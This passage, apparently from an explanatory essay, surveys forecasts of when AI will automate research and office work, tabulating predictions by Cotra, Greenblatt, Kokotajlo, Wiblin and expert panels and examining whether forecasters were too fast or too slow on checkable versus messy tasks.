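The companies' spending is weak evidence, though, because it may be cheaper to teach a model a common skill once than to have thousands of copies learn it separately, and the ability to make slides brings in customers whether or not automated research is close. Patel accepts the point about cost for common tools such as browsers, but thinks it doesn't account for how much of a job is specific to one company.

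A more serious challenge is that AI agents improved sharply without continual learning. Many programmers noticed the change in December 2025, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning that would explain it. He thinks more data and computing power made errors at each step rare enough that delegating a well-specified task became faster than doing it oneself. Agents may also use substitutes for continual learning, such as extensive notes, and companies can retrain their models more often.

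This shows that AI can do long software projects without learning the way people do, but it doesn't show the same for jobs that depend on unwritten local knowledge. Wiblin still found AI poor at running a shop or café. Patel had also predicted that AI would keep overcoming supposed obstacles without automating all office work, because people would then discover further requirements. That prediction is hard to test, since someone can always propose another missing ability. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel has since become more optimistic about the short term and now expects superintelligence by 2030.

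### Four questions that divide forecasters

In July 2026, Wiblin identified four uncertainties that he thinks explain most of the disagreement between people who expect superintelligence within a couple of years and those who expect it to take 15 years or more:

| Question | Answer that favours short timelines | Answer that favours long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| How many skills does AI need to improve itself without people? | Strong programming, adequate judgement and huge numbers of copies are enough | It needs nearly everything the best researchers can do |
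| Do current models lack a crucial ability that is hard to train? | No, or more scale will supply it | Yes, perhaps original insight or learning from few examples |
| How far does training on checkable tasks improve other work? | Far enough to reach human level | Only a little |
| How much would automating AI research speed up progress? | Perhaps ten or twenty times | Perhaps only twice, because computing power is scarce |

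Evidence since July has made the short-timeline answers to some of these questions more plausible. METR's study suggests that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic well before full automation, so a final speed-up of only two times looks rather low. Levent Alpöge credited Claude with a crucial suggestion in his November proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This is some evidence of original insight, which Wiblin had said would persuade him more than methodical searching. But Alpöge guided the work, and mathematical proofs can be checked very reliably.

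The third question matters most for hard-to-check fields and has the least new evidence. The published experiments that directly measure transfer use small models, and Wiblin suspects that AI companies know more from tests they haven't released. If transfer is weak, he expects AI to become superhuman at programming while remaining mediocre at running a small business or directing research. Automated research might eventually find a better way to train those skills, but it would need a way to tell whether the new method had worked.

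## What dates have forecasters given, and how have they fared?

Published forecasts of when AI will match people at intellectual work range from 2028 to about 2050. Forecasters disagree about the pace of progress, but they also forecast different events. Some predict when AI will replace an AI company's programmers, others when it will take over the company's research, and others when it will outperform good professionals in every office job.

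The AI Futures Project uses two main milestones in its forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the forecasts in August. In comments on the AI Futures Project blog, readers quote Kokotajlo's new date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI and the date Metaculus users then gave for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

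Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research forecasts two milestones in AI research. Parity is when AI becomes more valuable to the work than people are, and full automation is when firing all the people would slow the work by only about 5%. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, allowed a slowdown of up to 25% in her January predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Wiblin gave rough judgements in July instead of probabilities. The broadest milestone comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

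| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | January 2026 | Near-full automation of AI research (slowdown under 25%) | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Full automation of AI research (slowdown of about 5%) | About 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Parity in AI research | 30% by the end of 2028; median early 2031 |
| Cotra | Early 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 |
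| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030; 80% by January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Median November 2028 |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028, could still take until the mid-2030s |
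| Metaculus users | September 2026 | AGI, as Metaculus defines it | Median February 2033 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The forecasts also make different assumptions. For its August dates, the AI Futures Project assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Greenblatt allows for ordinary regulation but mostly ignores the chance of an aggressive policy response. After METR's November study of Anthropic, the group's Lifland, Halstead and colleagues replaced the August dates with much earlier ones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

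Subtracting one median date from another gives a misleading estimate of the time between two milestones. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for Top-Expert-Dominating AI are about 3.5 years apart. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expects the second milestone to follow in about 1.75 years. Each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and those chances add up and push the later median back.

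### Revisions during 2026

Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to slightly under 30% after seeing how well agents handled large, easily checked software projects. He warns that his numbers aren't very stable, and says he moved somewhat towards later dates in the week before publishing them.

Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Between their December and April updates, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In January, Wiblin said he would be shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he could imagine it. Of the evidence he listed, only AI's poor performance on messy real-world tasks moved him towards later dates.

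FutureSearch (2026) found that every forecaster it tracked who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In 2025, most revisions had been to later dates, including those by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the Metaculus community.

This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of forecasters suggests, because they largely reacted to the same coding agents and read each other's work. Kokotajlo, for example, partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt in estimating how quickly AI's help to programmers is growing. AI's progress in programming might lead to other abilities sooner, but it isn't direct evidence of how well AI will do work that is hard to check.

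### Waiting for the slowest occupation

The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the AI must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

One slow occupation can therefore delay the milestone by decades. Suppose AI meets the standard in 299 of 300 occupations by 2032, but doesn't meet it for chief executives until 2050. The milestone would then be reached in 2050, even though AI could do almost all office work 18 years earlier.

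In the same survey, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more, 20 years before the date for every occupation. For superforecasters, the dates were 2028 and 2047. Slower progress in some occupations probably explains only part of this gap, because completing a day's programming is also a much lower standard than outperforming the best tenth of a profession.

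However, the milestone allows AI to fail at up to 10% of the tasks in an occupation. AI could therefore meet the standard for lawyers while remaining poor at the customs law of a small country, which is a tiny part of what lawyers do.

The 2050 date also sounds earlier than it is, because it assumes that the milestone arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and the median dates for a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, given that it happens, were 2039, 2050 and 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives these rough overall chances:

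| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is only approximate, since it combines the medians of separate answers.

Strictly, the question asked when most panel members will agree that such AI exists, which could be later than its actual arrival. The institute had to correct an earlier report because of an error about questions framed this way, as readers discuss under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. (LEAP is the name of the panel.)

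Question wording has a large effect on the results of long-range surveys. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining AI researchers' answers about tasks with their answers about occupations, because a survey had separate questions about each. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites older median forecasts of 2116 for automating all human jobs and, from superforecasters, 2081 for AGI. The fall from 2081 to 2047 suggests that superforecasters now expect faster progress, but the questions were different.

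The panel's experts also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. They found that most forecasts were of much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence imply.

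Wiblin's list of forecasts includes Toby Ord's *Broad timelines*. If superintelligence arrived in 2030 and the slowest jobs took the full 20 years that Ord allows for, AI would reach senior level in those jobs around 2050. Someone could therefore expect superintelligence soon and still agree with the median expert about every occupation.

### Cotra's ten predictions

In January 2026, Cotra chose five kinds of task and made two predictions about each. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. On 13 August, she scored them on Planned Obsolescence with help from two AI models:

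| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Achieved | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not achieved |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from achieved |
| Video | Make a four-minute video with a fairly coherent plot | Close | Make a short film that could pass for a festival entry | Not achieved |
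| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably achieved | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an acclaimed one | Not achieved |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Achieved | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Ambiguous |

Cotra judged that AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, somewhat ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on track in logistics and video. She thought AI had beaten the harder mathematics prediction "in spirit" because its original results were good enough, but other people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper. She scored her predictions before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, so AI is now even further ahead in mathematics.

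The birthday party was hard to score because nobody had publicly documented an AI organising one. Cotra thought AI had every skill the task needed and might already be able to do it for someone willing to spend more on setting up the agent than a child's party is worth. She was much surer that AI could not yet organise the wedding, because an AI that could would be easy to sell. She also thought poor reliability and judgement would cause serious problems in such a large project.

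Overall, she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. If her probabilities were right, AI should complete five of the ten tasks by the end of December. By mid-August, about 60% of the way through the period, it had completed roughly four, including the mathematics paper. At a steady pace, it would have completed three. One extra success is weak evidence, so her estimate depends mostly on her impression of how comfortably AI passed some tasks and how close it came on others.

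Cotra also warned that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them disproportionately easy for AI. Her predictions therefore probably overstate how quickly AI is improving at ordinary messy work.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters most clearly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. By November 2026, AI had solved one of the problems and helped to solve another.

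Experts who gave low probabilities often argued that these problems required deep new concepts or a different kind of AI. Those who gave high probabilities pointed out that proofs can be checked. Many also relied on a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving a problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They correctly expected that problem to be solved, but it was OpenAI that announced the solution.

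Some of the low probabilities were mostly due to the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Many respondents thought this almost ruled out the earlier dates, so they may have expected AI to find a proof sooner than their answers suggest.

A single surprise also can't show that a 10% forecast was unreasonable, but it does help to choose between forecasters. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 10% or less, so the outcome was at least five times as likely under the optimists' forecasts.

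Other forecasts are mixed. In late 2025, the Metaculus page for isinlor (2020), *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*, listed related forecasts of June 2035 for AI to solve one on its own and publish the solution, and September 2031 for anyone to solve the next one. But a larger group gave a 58% chance in Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* Someone who quoted only the first two forecasts would conclude that the crowd had predicted dates that were far too late.

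Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress on easier tests. Hadshar describes a four-month tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

Software forecasts have become outdated within weeks. At the start of the institute's spring 2026 survey, AI's time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, although horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. METR reported a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

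Cotra made a similar mistake. In January, she predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by December. She later wrote on Planned Obsolescence that a February model already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. She then guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

Even people who follow AI closely have misjudged the near future. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy thought it would take another decade to make agents work, then changed his mind within two months. In July 2026, Wiblin said that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected hadn't arrived yet. Three months later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems.

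Forecasting is an important case because feedback is slower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. AI and professionals were roughly tied in 2026, so Cowen's estimate was much closer.

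### Forecasts that were too fast

Cotra made the opposite mistake in December 2024, when she predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025 and almost all her predictions were too high. The main exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after her forecast.

She also predicted that leading AI companies' combined annual revenue would reach $17 billion. It reached about $30.5 billion, though she suspects her starting figure was too low. So that year, she overestimated progress on easily scored tests and underestimated commercial use.

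Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that Cotra came third out of 421 in a forecasting contest. Most entrants had found the contest through social media or an AI newsletter, and as a group they expected very rapid progress.

The *AI 2027* scenario has also been somewhat too fast. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they counted. The scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which was too early. Its largest error was in a survey measure of public attention to AI, which had not risen as predicted.

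The group also found that AI was speeding up AI research less than in the scenario. In comments on an essay by Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that they had overestimated the speed-up in 2025, when the scenario begins, but that it had since grown about as much as they expected. AI companies' revenue, however, was higher than in the scenario.

### Do the errors have a pattern?

One possible pattern is that forecasters are too slow on tasks that are easy to check, and about right or too fast on messy ones. The cases partly fit:

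| | Too slow | Roughly right so far | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Research mathematics; benchmarks predicted in 2022; length of software tasks | One Metaculus forecast on Millennium problems | Cotra's benchmark scores for 2025 |
| **Hard to check or messy** | Matching top forecasters; revenue | Cotra's logistics and video tasks | Speed-up of AI research in *AI 2027* |

The evidence for the pattern is strongest in mathematics and software, but every cell has at least one case. Revenue is easy to count, but it belongs in the second row because it depends on whether AI is useful in ordinary work.

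The direction of the errors also depends on who made the forecasts. *AI 2027* came from people who expected unusually rapid progress, and it somewhat overestimated the pace. The expert panel expected much slower progress and underestimated it. The evidence so far is closer to the middle of that range than to either group's expectations, so the average error depends mostly on whose forecasts are included.

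The choice of questions alone could produce much of the pattern. A good forecasting question needs a clear result by a fixed date, which favours the kind of well-specified tasks AI tends to be good at. Dramatic successes also prompt people to check old predictions. Cotra reviewed all ten of hers after deciding that AI had beaten the one about publishing mathematics.

People also take longer to notice when AI succeeds at messy tasks. Suppose AI learns to prove a theorem and to organise a birthday party, each a year earlier than forecast. The proof is public within days, but nobody documents a successful party for another year. The theorem forecast then looks a year too late and the party forecast looks exactly right, although both were a year too late.

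Practical use can take longer still. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster suggests that driverless technology develops faster than companies can deploy it, because they face different regulations in each city. A forecast that counts a capability only once it is widely used may look accurate while underestimating what AI can do.

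None of these scored forecasts concerns a niche profession. Some branches of mathematics have few specialists, but their proofs are unusually easy to check. Epoch AI has published forecasts for one employee's own job, which are more relevant. They give AI a 5% chance of writing a publishable article from supplied data, with two rounds of staff comments, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029. We will learn little if AI fails this year, because failure was the expected result.

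Testing for a pattern in niche fields would take many such forecasts. Suppose forecasters gave a median date for AI to match specialists in each of five small fields. Even if the dates were unbiased and the outcomes independent, AI would match specialists ahead of the forecast date in at least four fields about 19% of the time by chance. With 20 fields, it would be early in 15 or more only about 2% of the time. The outcomes wouldn't be independent, since one much better model could make AI early in all the fields at once, so forecasters would also need results from several years.
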